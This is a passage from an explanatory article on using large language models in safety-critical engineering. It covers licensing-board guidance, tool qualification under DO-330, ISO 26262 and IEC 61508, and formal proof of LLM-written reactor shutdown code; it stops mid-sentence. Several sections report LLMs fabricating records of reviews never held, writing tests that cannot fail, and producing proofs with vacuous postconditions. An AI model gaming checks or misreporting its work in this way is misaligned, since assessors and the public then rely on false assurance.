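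The NCEES statement of 2025 is somewhat more specific. Engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them, and AI-generated results "should be verifiable", with clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions. A strict reading would exclude outputs that nobody can verify, but "should" allows some exceptions. NCEES also urged the state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. In January 2026, the Idaho board sent the statement to its licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explains that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule.

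North Carolina took the council's approach further. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved on 16 July of that year, build on the state's existing rule on responsible charge. An engineer who uses AI must:

- exercise direct control and oversee all the data that goes into the tool;
- supervise the work while it is in progress as well as at the end;
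- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions;
- keep detailed records, including the tool's inputs and outputs;
- be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program.

The last condition is unusual, and its effect depends on what "reproducing" means. It presumably means reaching the same engineering result, since even the LLM may not produce the same words twice. An engineer can easily do that for the reactor's voting logic, which takes a few lines of code, but a hazard list is harder. Suppose the LLM lists a hazard that the engineer would never have thought of, such as a cleaning fluid that reacts with residue in the vessel. The engineer could not have reproduced that entry but can confirm it, and deleting it would be unreasonable. The condition makes most sense as a test of whether the engineer understands the work well enough to do it.

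Even on that reading, the condition is a test of ability. An engineer who could write the shutdown code by hand meets it without doing so, and can still miss an error when in a hurry. The condition does help with problems like Engineer A's, because someone who cannot do the work unaided is unlikely to notice what is missing from it.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, advises in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) that engineers should not rely on AI outputs in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning" behind the output. Ontario's regulator has since adopted the document as a guideline. Taken literally, this condition would nearly ban LLMs from safety-critical work, because even their developers cannot fully trace how a model reaches a particular answer. The BC regulator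 probably did not intend that, since it lists ChatGPT and Copilot as examples and explains how to document the use of AI. A workable reading is that engineers must understand why the result is correct, even if they cannot trace how the model produced it.

The advisory asks engineers to consider whether they can check the tool's output before acting on it, or would have to make a decision that cannot be fully verified. It calls for extra measures, such as independent review, when the risk warrants them. For records, it suggests noting the tool's make and version, running test cases through it, and keeping the inputs and outputs.

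However, its classification of AI tools leaves a gap. The advisory calls a system "static" if it no longer changes after training, and states that such a system gives identical outputs for identical inputs. "Dynamic" systems keep learning, so engineers may need to validate their outputs at each use. Most LLMs don't change after training, but their outputs still vary from run to run because of the word-by-word sampling described earlier. An engineer who followed the labels could therefore test an LLM once and then trust it, although the advisory separately mentions lack of repeatability as a risk.

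PEGNL's guideline is the most direct about what engineers cannot verify. PEGNL expects engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers, vary the inputs, look for conditions in which it fails, and record the results. The guideline says that full verification of most LLM-based tools "may not be practical", because nobody outside the supplier can inspect the model or its training data. Engineers must then compensate with closer oversight and an independent review of each output before they rely on it. They also need evidence that the supplier is reputable and that the tool suits the task.

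This means engineers must check the tool's output rather than the tool itself, which is sensible where the output can be checked. For the shutdown code, an engineer can test the vote without considering how the LLM works. For the hazard list, "independent review" might mean that a second analyst reads the LLM's list or makes a fresh one without seeing it, and the guideline doesn't specify which. A fresh list is likely to reveal more omissions because the analyst doesn't start from the LLM's list, but it is also more expensive, as the £20,000 check in the earlier example was.

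More guidance is likely. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) commits the national body to supporting provincial and territorial regulators as they write it.

### The people who build and sell the AI

These rules all apply to engineers who use AI tools, but NSPE also wants standards for the people who make AI systems. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE has since added those who "deploy" such systems, and now asks for the systems to be explainable as well as transparent.

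The word "direct" limits the proposal to cases such as an AI pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake. The developers of a general-purpose LLM could argue that their product affects the public only through an engineer who checks its work. The proposal would also be a large change to American practice, because most states exempt engineers employed by manufacturers from licensing. Many people who write software for cars, aircraft and industrial controllers therefore have no seal, and responsible charge in the licensing sense does not apply to them. Their work is governed mainly by their employers and the technical standards.

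AI suppliers also impose conditions by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. An engineer who reviews an LLM's draft and decides whether to use it probably complies, so the condition matters more when an AI component acts by itself. The policies do not define an adequate review. Suppliers often revise these terms, so a firm would need to check the version in force for each project.

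### Enforcement so far

Newfoundland's regulator warns that engineers who ignore its guidelines may face discipline and cannot blame the software. If someone complains, its committee will look for evidence of how the engineer chose the tool, verified the output and reported the use of AI. In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's state board, Evans (2026) tells licensees that the burden of proving responsible charge is on them, which is one reason the board emphasizes records.

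Boards have yet to show publicly how they would apply these rules to a particular engineer. Evans counts 164 cases of all kinds in North Carolina in the 2025 fiscal year. He explains the board's AI guidelines, but the only misuse of AI he reports is the creation of fraudulent documents. Florida's board processed 192 complaints and issued 17 final orders in the year to June 2025, according to the newsletter that carried Raybon's article. Neither source names an engineer disciplined over AI-produced work. Such cases may exist, since North Carolina keeps investigations confidential until it cites a licensee or takes action.

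Complaints also depend on someone noticing a fault. Client W could see that the dimensions on the plans did not match. But if an LLM omits a hazard from the reactor's hazard list and the engineer seals the list, it looks complete, and nobody has a reason to complain until the vessel bursts.

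## When may a tool's output be relied on without checking it?

Licensing boards tell engineers to check what an AI tool produces. Safety standards have to be more detailed, because engineers have always used some tools without checking their output. For example, few people read the machine code a compiler produces. The standards allow this only after tool qualification, which requires evidence that the tool works.

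### The common rule

A tool needs qualification only when engineers rely on its output without independent verification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied this rule to AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. It wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that tools relied on in safety-related work without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

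The rule is much older than LLMs. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that a qualified tool has to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. The handbook reproduces three questions that the FAA used to decide whether a tool needs qualification:

- Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one?
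- Will the tool's output go without the verification that the standard prescribes?
- Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires?

The tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes. Engineers who verify the output properly can answer no to the second question, so their tool doesn't need it. Kornecki notes that many development tools have been used on certified aircraft without qualification, because checking the output takes much less effort than qualifying the tool and leads to the same result.

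EASA's word "fully" could be confusing, because engineers can hardly ever fully verify code in the strict sense, whoever wrote it. The FAA's second question refers only to the reviews and tests that the standard prescribes, which code written by people has to pass too. The standards therefore don't exclude code merely because it came from an unreliable source, as long as engineers do all the prescribed checking.

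### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C gives aircraft software a level based on how serious a failure would be, from A (the most serious) to D. Its companion document, DO-330, contains the detailed rules for qualifying tools. How much evidence a tool needs depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets.

- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
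- Criterion 2 applies if the tool could fail to detect an error and engineers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could fail to detect an error but nothing else depends on its results. Most testing tools belong here.

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, publishes the resulting grid of tool qualification levels (TQLs). Its levels match the official ones in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

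| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding tool qualification level, and according to Rapita Systems requires almost as much rigour as level A software. A tool that writes level A code therefore needs far more evidence than one that tests it. This makes sense because a testing tool's mistake matters only if the code already contains an error.

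### Cars: ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, a tool's rating depends partly on how its output is checked. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, explains that engineers have to identify how each tool could fail and which measures would detect or avoid the failure. *ISO 26262 Essentials*, which Iskande wrote for the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the two judgements they then make.

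The first is tool impact. A tool is rated TI1 if there is a good argument that its malfunction could neither introduce a safety-related error nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is tool error detection. TD1 means high confidence that the project would prevent or detect the tool's malfunction and the wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers every other case. Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

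| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) needs no qualification. The name is slightly misleading, because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence.

A TD1 rating is attractive because the tool then needs no qualification. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* warns that the claim needs strong support, such as laborious reviews of the tool's results or a second, redundant tool, and that a tool considered on its own often cannot earn TD1. The rating therefore depends on how a team works, and the same LLM could be TD1 in one company and TD3 in another.

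At TCL2 or TCL3, the engineers must qualify the tool. The standard offers four methods: showing a record of earlier use in comparable conditions, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, validating the tool by testing, and developing it under a safety standard. The choice depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D (the strictest) that sets how rigorous development must be.

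### Industrial plant: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* relates these classes to how a tool can introduce errors or fail to detect them.

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable program, as with a text editor.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce something that can contribute to the executable program, as a compiler does.

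For T2 and T3 tools, engineers need documentation of how the tool behaves and an assessment of how much they rely on it. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual. If this evidence is missing, they have to find another way to control any faults the tool may have put into the program.

A tool's class depends on what the tool does, so checking the output does not move a code generator from T3 to T1. A check counts as one of the other means of control. The common rule still holds in effect, though IEC 61508 states it less explicitly than the other two standards do. According to a reader's comment below Iskande's article, the people revising IEC 61508 are trying to clarify the option of validating the output.

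### The shutdown code under each scheme

One example is the LLM that writes the code for the reactor's two-out-of-three vote. Normally only IEC 61508 would apply to a chemical plant, but we include the other two schemes for comparison. Because a burst vessel would kill everyone on shift, we assume the code is level A in the aviation scheme and ASIL D in the automotive one. "Checked" here means that engineers do all the verification the standard prescribes.

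| Scheme | Code checked | Check dropped |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | No qualification needed | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 and qualification for ASIL D |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with the checks controlling the LLM's faults | T3, with evidence needed that the LLM conforms to its specification |

Under the aviation scheme, the LLM needs no qualification if its output is checked, but needs the most demanding level if it is not. If the engineers only skim the code and skip the prescribed tests, the answer to the FAA's second question is still yes and the tool needs qualification. Under ISO 26262, a partial check might justify the intermediate rating, TD2.

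Projects may drop a check without noticing. Suppose the team lets a second LLM write the tests and nobody reviews them. The second LLM meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Without that qualification, its tests are not acceptable evidence, so nobody has properly verified the code. The first LLM therefore needs TQL-1 again.

The risk is realistic. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of an LLM-written test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. The test gets its "expected" temperature by calling the same function, so it can never fail. A test of the reactor's vote could have the same fault if it took the controller's own output for two high sensor readings as the expected result. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software for tracking this kind of work, but the example is easy to verify.

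The schemes are less helpful with the LLM's other job, listing hazards. The usual examples of T1 tools in IEC 61508 include those that support requirements work without generating code, so an LLM that drafts a hazard list could easily end up in the class with the fewest demands. DO-178C starts from the results of the aircraft's safety assessment and mostly does not cover how people produce them. ISO 26262 does better because it would require the engineers to explain what else would reveal a missing hazard. If they have no good answer, the tool is TI2 and TD3.

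### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

A team that wants to use an LLM's output without checking it has to qualify the LLM, and Seres regards qualification under DO-330 as "currently not feasible for LLMs". The obstacles, which are not equally serious, are opaque training and the three already discussed: the missing specification, varying outputs and supplier updates.

Evidence that a tool can be relied on starts with a complete description of its correct behaviour. In *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (2025), Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company, lists what this description covers for a car project, including the tool's intended use, inputs and outputs, configuration options, known issues and behaviour under abnormal conditions. LLVM is a widely used set of compiler components, unrelated to LLMs. A compiler's supplier can write such a description, but nobody can write a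 complete one for an LLM that accepts any request in plain English.

A team could narrow the task until it can write the description. For instance, it might allow the LLM only to turn a voting rule, written in a fixed format, into a C function. That removes most of the obstacle, but a short conventional program could do the same job and would be much easier to qualify, so there would be little reason to use an LLM.

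**Varying outputs.** The older aviation standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, which it defined as tools that produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. An LLM on its usual settings fails this test, but a company can keep a downloaded model unchanged and set it to always choose the most likely word.

Some variation may remain even then. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A shared server may change the order depending on how busy it is. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model outputs. A company that controls its own hardware and software can probably remove this variation too. As Kornecki points out, the definition does not depend on how the tool generates its output, so a frozen model could in principle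 count as deterministic.

A deterministic tool can still be wrong. A frozen model that gets a prompt wrong gets it wrong every time, and small changes in wording can change its output. Suppose a team tries 1,000 typical prompts and every result is correct. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The test therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. A project with 2,000 functions could still expect up to six faulty ones. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 correct results in a row, and the prompts would have to be a fair sample of those the engineers will use later.

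Opaque training is a much bigger obstacle at stricter qualification levels. At TQL-5, the team mainly has to show that the tool meets its requirements, so the team can treat it as a black box. At TQL-1, the team also needs the tool's design, code and test records. Kornecki thought that the qualification of an ordinary commercial tool was "most likely doomed" if the supplier would not disclose such details.

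A model that anyone can download is still opaque. The team can read all its weights, but nobody designed them one by one to meet a requirement. Standard measures of test coverage don't help much either, because the program that runs the model is fairly short and executes much the same lines for every prompt. A handful of prompts could cover nearly all of the program while revealing almost nothing about the model's mistakes. Opacity is therefore a much greater problem for an LLM that writes level A code than for one that only looks for errors in it.

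Supplier updates make qualifying a tool more expensive, but not impossible. Compilers change too. Urribarri describes LLVM as large, evolving and highly configurable, yet many vendors have qualified compilers based on it. They qualify a particular version, and EASA's guidance expects an impact analysis when a project introduces a new one. A project that freezes its AI model avoids unannounced changes but misses later improvements.

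Freezing the model therefore largely addresses variation and updates, but not the missing specification or the opacity. The four methods in ISO 26262 have similar limits. A frozen model can build up a record of use, but this takes years, and the record is only meaningful if somebody checks the outputs. Validation by testing is limited by the sample sizes discussed above. The other two methods depend on how the supplier developed the tool, and developers of general-purpose LLMs do not train them under a safety standard.

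A checker may be easier to qualify than the LLM. Once the controller has classified each of the three sensors as reading high or not, there are only eight combinations, and a small conventional program could compare the generated vote with the requirement for all of them. Even at level A, this program would need only TQL-5 under criterion 3, or TQL-4 under criterion 2 if its result also justifies dropping another process. The LLM would need no qualification for the work the checker verifies.

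### Can LLM-written code meet the standards at all?

Some specialists doubt that checked code would be acceptable either. In July 2025, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list wrote of the "inexorable replacement" of conventional code by LLMs in safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2025), a system-safety specialist, replied in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the quick answer to whether conventional code "developed" by an LLM can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262 is "no". His reason was that the software part of IEC 61508 has over 50 documentation requirements. An LLM might hallucinate that it had met them all, he wrote, but no human would take the claim seriously. He added that, as far as he knew, none of these regulatory regimes makes provision for LLM-generated code.

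Ladkin's argument is about the records. He does not claim that an LLM cannot write a correct voting function, or that its function would differ from an engineer's. If engineers write the requirements and the design, do the reviews and tests, and use the LLM only to draft the code, they can produce the same documents as before, so his objection does not apply. His quotation marks around "developed" suggest that he was thinking of an LLM doing the whole job.

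The missing records still matter. Some documents describe the software, and a reader can check them against it. Others report events, for example that a named person reviewed the design and that the team corrected the faults. An LLM can write a convincing record of a review that never took place. Inspecting the code later cannot make that record true, and an assessor who sees only the documents may not be able to tell that it is false. This is probably the strongest version of Ladkin's objection, and it also applies to teams that write their own code but let an LLM fill in the forms.

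The point about missing provisions is weaker, because the standards' tool rules already cover anything that generates code. Under IEC 61508, the LLM would be a T3 tool, and the engineers could rely on checks to control its faults. A cautious assessor might well refuse to accept this at the highest integrity levels.

A better reason for caution, which Ladkin does not raise, is that passing the prescribed checks could provide less assurance for code written by an LLM than for code written by an engineer. An engineer's own understanding of the requirement is a first defence against errors, and the checks are a second. With an LLM, the checks may be the only defence, unless the engineer using it understands the problem as well as an author would.

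The practical benefit may also be smaller than it appears. If the code is only one of more than 50 items, drafting it faster saves a modest part of the total effort. Employers who want larger savings will be tempted to use LLMs for the documents and reviews too, where the common rule is harder to satisfy.

### Keeping a person in the loop

Charrier (2026) argued in *AI-Based Tooling* that engineers need "a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, presented this as work in progress at a June 2026 workshop in London held by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The workshop did not adopt it as a common position. He asked how the AI's developers had trained it, whether anyone could estimate its false alarms and missed errors, and whether anyone could explain its decisions. A revised standard could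 specify how to answer these questions, but somebody would still have to produce the evidence.

Requiring a human "in the loop" is also less demanding than the existing rule, which requires a person or a qualified tool to carry out a particular check. Someone who only clicks "accept" is arguably in the loop. EASA's conference paper similarly warns that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough for AI systems in general.

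One of Charrier's examples of useful AI shows why the kind of check matters. He suggests that AI could read existing code, identify its intended function and write its requirements. Suppose someone mistakenly programmed the reactor's controller to shut down only when all three sensors read high. An LLM could turn this into a requirement for three high readings, and the code would then pass every test against it. A person who compared the requirement with the code would find that they agree. Only someone who went back to the reactor's safety needs would notice the mistake.

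A tool presented at the same workshop avoids some of these problems because it reviews work without changing it. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI reviewer of software requirements for DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for vehicles. The tool checks whether the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller ones. Conventional software handles five of its eight processing stages, and an LLM does most of the work in only one. The tool grades each requirement, and a person decides what to do about it. The two Nvidia engineers tune the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss defects.

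They expect the tool to be rated TI2, because it could hide an error in the requirements, and TD1, because other measures would catch its mistakes. Together these give TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. The expected rating is their own, not an independent assessor's, and it applies only if nobody uses the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

The classification follows the standard, but TD1 is hard to reconcile with the argument for having the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that people cannot do all the reviewing by hand, since thousands of documents and other items produce tens of millions of pairs to compare. Even 5,000 items form about 12.5 million pairs, and comparing them all at one minute per pair would take roughly 26,000 eight-hour days. If people cannot make these comparisons, they can't be relied on to catch what the tool misses. The presenters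 rely partly on later stages of development to catch missed errors, but acknowledge that late discovery can affect safety.

Whether the TD1 rating is justified depends on what Nvidia does when the tool raises no alarms. If reviewers still work as thoroughly as before and use the tool only as an additional check, its misses leave the project no worse off, and TD1 seems defensible. If they skip a pair because the tool raised no alarm, the engineers are relying on unchecked output and would have to lower the rating to TD2 or TD3 and qualify the tool. The software would be the same in both cases, so an assessor would need to look at what the reviewers do.

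Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, goes much further towards automation. He proposes AI tools for software architecture, code, tests and reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis, which examines code without running it, would validate the output, and people would intervene only rarely. This fits the common rule if conventional checks can replace human ones, which is doubtful for architecture and reviews. For instance, a coverage tool can show that the tests ran every line of the shutdown code, but not that the design includes every shutdown the reactor needs. Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical.

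Thomas and Wagner classify these uses by the LLM's impact, its autonomy and the observability of its output. The German abstract of an extended version of their talk calls this the IAO taxonomy. Impact and observability resemble the two ratings in ISO 26262. On this view, the reactor's voting code and the hazard list both have a high impact, but only the code is easy to observe, because nothing in the list shows that a hazard is missing.

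Autonomy has no direct equivalent in the older schemes, which were written for tools that carry out one defined step. An LLM agent might write code, run the tests and revise both a hundred times overnight. Each change might be easy to check, but there could be more changes than anyone will read. Thomas and Wagner conclude that LLMs can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without suitable safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

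### New rules for AI tools

Regulators and standards committees have started to write rules for these tools. EASA's September 2026 paper is the clearest statement so far, but it is meant for discussion and is not binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes separate work on trustworthy AI tools in the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027. The FAA's policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), applies to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to the tools manufacturers use to develop aircraft software.

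ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety, may be the most relevant text from a standards committee. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft's proposed scope includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists an appendix to the draft that covers how to classify and qualify AI tools. That appendix could fill the gap Charrier identified if it explains what evidence can replace a complete specification.

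EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, published in November 2025, may be stricter about AI verification tools. *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, from the drone website 120magl, reports that the rules exclude such tools from their scope if they lack independent human checks. The exclusion is not a ban, but a manufacturer could not use the rules to justify an AI reviewer whose output nobody checks. The manufacturer would still have to qualify the reviewer under DO-330 or verify the work in some other way.

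## Which AI outputs can be checked by test or proof?

The standards let engineers use an LLM's code without qualifying the LLM if they carry out the prescribed checks. For some outputs, a check can show whether the output is correct in every case, and the model's general unreliability then no longer matters. Such a check needs a precise requirement and a method that covers all the inputs. The reactor's shutdown code partly meets both conditions.

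### From eight cases to 281 trillion

Suppose the controller has already classified each sensor as reading too high (1) or not (0). The vote then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs, and engineers can write down the right answer for each. The last column below shows the answers from a faulty LLM draft that omits the pair A and C.

| A | B | C | Shutdown required | Faulty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
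| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | **No** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who tried four or five combinations could easily miss the error. Testing all eight takes no noticeable time and fully verifies the vote, as long as the function keeps no state between calls.

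A real controller receives numbers. If three sensors each send a 16-bit reading, each reading has 65,536 possible values, and together they have 2^48 combinations, or about 281 trillion. Testing them all would take about nine years at a million tests a second, but only a little over three days on a cluster that ran a billion a second. Suppose, however, that the controller stops the plant only when two successive sets of readings show high pressure, so that a moment of electrical noise does not cause a shutdown. There are then 2^96 combinations, and testing them all would take the same cluster about 2.5 trillion years.

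Engineers can sometimes use the structure of the code to reduce the number of tests. If the code compares each reading with the limit separately, they can test each comparison on all 65,536 values and then test the vote on all eight combinations of results, for a total of 196,616 tests. This is valid only if no reading affects another sensor's comparison. The tests do not establish that, so someone has to show it with a small proof about the code.

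### Static analysis, model checking and deductive proof

Suppose the LLM's code adds a calibration correction of 200 to each reading, stores the sum in 16 bits and compares it with a limit of 40,000. Sixteen bits can hold numbers only up to 65,535. A reading of 65,400 gives a sum of 65,600, which is too large, so the computer subtracts 65,536 and stores 64. At the highest pressures, the controller therefore registers almost no pressure and leaves the reactor running. Tests at ordinary pressures and just above the limit would still pass.

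Static analysis can find this without running the code. One common form tracks the range of values that each variable can take. The reading lies between 0 and 65,535, so the corrected reading lies between 200 and 65,735, and the tool warns that the upper end does not fit. Working with ranges covers every input, but it is imprecise. If the sensor never sends a value above 60,000, the warning is a false alarm, and the tool will keep giving it unless someone supplies that limit. Such tools mainly look for faults that can occur in any program, such as overflow or division by zero, so they would not warn about code that wrongly waits for all three sensors to read high.

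Bounded model checking compares the code with its requirement, which an engineer writes as an assertion, a statement that must be true at a given point in the program. Here the assertion could be that the controller orders a shutdown exactly when at least two corrected pressures exceed 40,000, with the sums calculated in full. The tool translates the code and the opposite of the assertion into one logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true, which would be a case where the code breaks the assertion. It might find that two sensors at 65,400 and one at zero produce no shutdown, and the engineer can run that case to confirm the failure. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the assertion holds for every input within the bound.

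A bounded check covers only a limited number of steps. A controller repeats the same loop for years, and a check of 100 rounds will miss a counter that overflows after 65,536 rounds. For voting logic that keeps no state between rounds, checking one round is enough, and the result is as good as a proof.

Deductive proof removes the bound. Engineers can use it in languages such as Dafny, which has a built-in verifier, or SPARK, a version of Ada for high-integrity software. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The engineer gives each function a contract. Its precondition describes the states in which the program may call the function, and its postcondition describes what must be true when the function finishes. The verifier turns the code and contract into logical conditions, and a solver tries to prove each one. Where one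 function calls another, the verifier checks that the caller meets the precondition and then relies on the postcondition, without re-examining the called function's code.

Loops need an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round. For a controller that waits for two successive high votes, the invariant could be that a stored flag is set exactly when the previous vote was high. The verifier checks this for the start and for one arbitrary round, which covers any number of rounds. If a proof fails, the code may still be right because, as Li and Song point out, the contract may lack an assumption that the proof needs.

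None of these methods depends on who wrote the code. The formula is the same whether an engineer or an LLM wrote the function, so most of the obstacles to qualifying an LLM no longer apply. The LLM's opaque training and changing output don't matter, because the proof is about the specific draft being checked.

### What a proof takes for granted

The blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists what people still have to trust after a proof, including the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment. These matter a good deal for the reactor.

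The proof usually covers the source code, but a compiler could translate correct source into faulty machine code. Researchers have closed this gap in some cases. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) mentions a formally verified C compiler.

A function can return the right answer too late to prevent a vessel from bursting. The basic form of deductive proof guarantees the postcondition only if the function finishes, so it permits a function that never does. Dafny's verifier also requires a proof that the function finishes, but not that it finishes by a deadline. Engineers need a separate analysis to find the longest time the code can take on the actual processor.

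A proof also does not cover a shutdown valve that sticks, or two sensors on the same blocked pipe. When the pipe is blocked, both sensors read low, so the voting logic correctly counts only one high reading and the reactor keeps running.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) turns these points into conditions for using a proof in a safety case. The proof must be sound, the tools must be qualified, and the verified model must correspond to the system as built, with traceable assumptions. Tool qualification is therefore still required, but for the verifier instead of the LLM.

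### Can LLMs write the proofs?

The effort required has been the main obstacle to formal proof. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* and noted that verifiers like Dafny remain rare in practice because of the effort they take. Kleppmann finds formal methods uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft, and predicts that AI will change this. Using an LLM to write proofs is attractive because a bad proof does little damage, since the verifier rejects it and the LLM tries again.

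The measured success rates depend heavily on how much the model has to write.

- The easiest task is to fill in missing hints. In the benchmark DafnyBench, models receive Dafny programs without some of the assertions and invariants that the verifier needs, and must restore enough of them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent for the strongest single model in a later one.
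- *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the model gets a formal specification of one of 77 classical algorithms and writes both the code and the proof. Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3 percent in Dafny. The rates fell to 24.7 percent in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and to 7.8 percent in Lean, where the model has to construct the proof explicitly.
- Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, built a pipeline that starts from a problem description and produces the specification, the code and the proof. On 687 programming-contest problems with ten attempts each, 535 of 6,870 attempts succeeded, or 7.79 percent. The best earlier published rate on these problems was 5.51 percent, for GPT-5.5, but the two systems did not have the same number of attempts or chances to repair their work.

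Program size also affects how often models can verify code. Li and Song cite a benchmark in which models verified over 58 percent of single functions but only 3.69 percent of programs with several interdependent functions. Almost any real controller is a program of the second kind, so the lower figure may be the most relevant one for engineers.

These rates come from different models and tasks, and newer models will probably do better. Failures also add work more than danger, since everyone can see when a proof has failed. Repeated attempts also help. In *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 roughly tripled its pass rate in Dafny by revising its work. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that uses an LLM to optimise programs and a formal check to reject faulty results. The check initially rejected 19 programs, and the system produced an acceptable version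 of each within nine rounds.

There is less evidence from production software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how their company, Runtime Verification, translates cryptographic Rust code into Lean with conventional tools and has AI provers work on the proofs. Engineers must trust the translation, since the proof is about the Lean version. In *High Voltage*, the software company Galois announced an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed code from WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections. It presented this as a test of whether the approach works at scale.

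*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is the most enthusiastic account, and claims that machine verification has become essential to productivity because AI now writes code so fast. Its evidence comes from one formal-methods specialist working with many AI agents, and it explicitly makes no claim beyond that case. An engineering firm without such a specialist should not expect the same results.

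Galois also warns in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that models may be repeating memorised proof patterns. This is a good reason to doubt that benchmark scores will carry over to new code, but memorisation does not make a finished proof less reliable, because the verifier checks each step regardless of where the model got it.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

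A verifier checks code only against the formal requirement it is given, which may demand very little. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 small programming problems ten times each, using another research team's method, in which the model first writes its solution in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to the specification. For most accepted programs, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

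The researchers blame the way such results are usually counted. The example they gave the model was copied from the original method and had no postcondition, so it did little to prompt the model to write one. They add that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Even so, at most 5.3 percent of the accepted programs could have had a useful one.

A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only demands a result of zero or more. For the list 5, 3, 7, a function that returns 0 passes. The same mistake is easy to make with the reactor. Suppose the LLM writes this postcondition:

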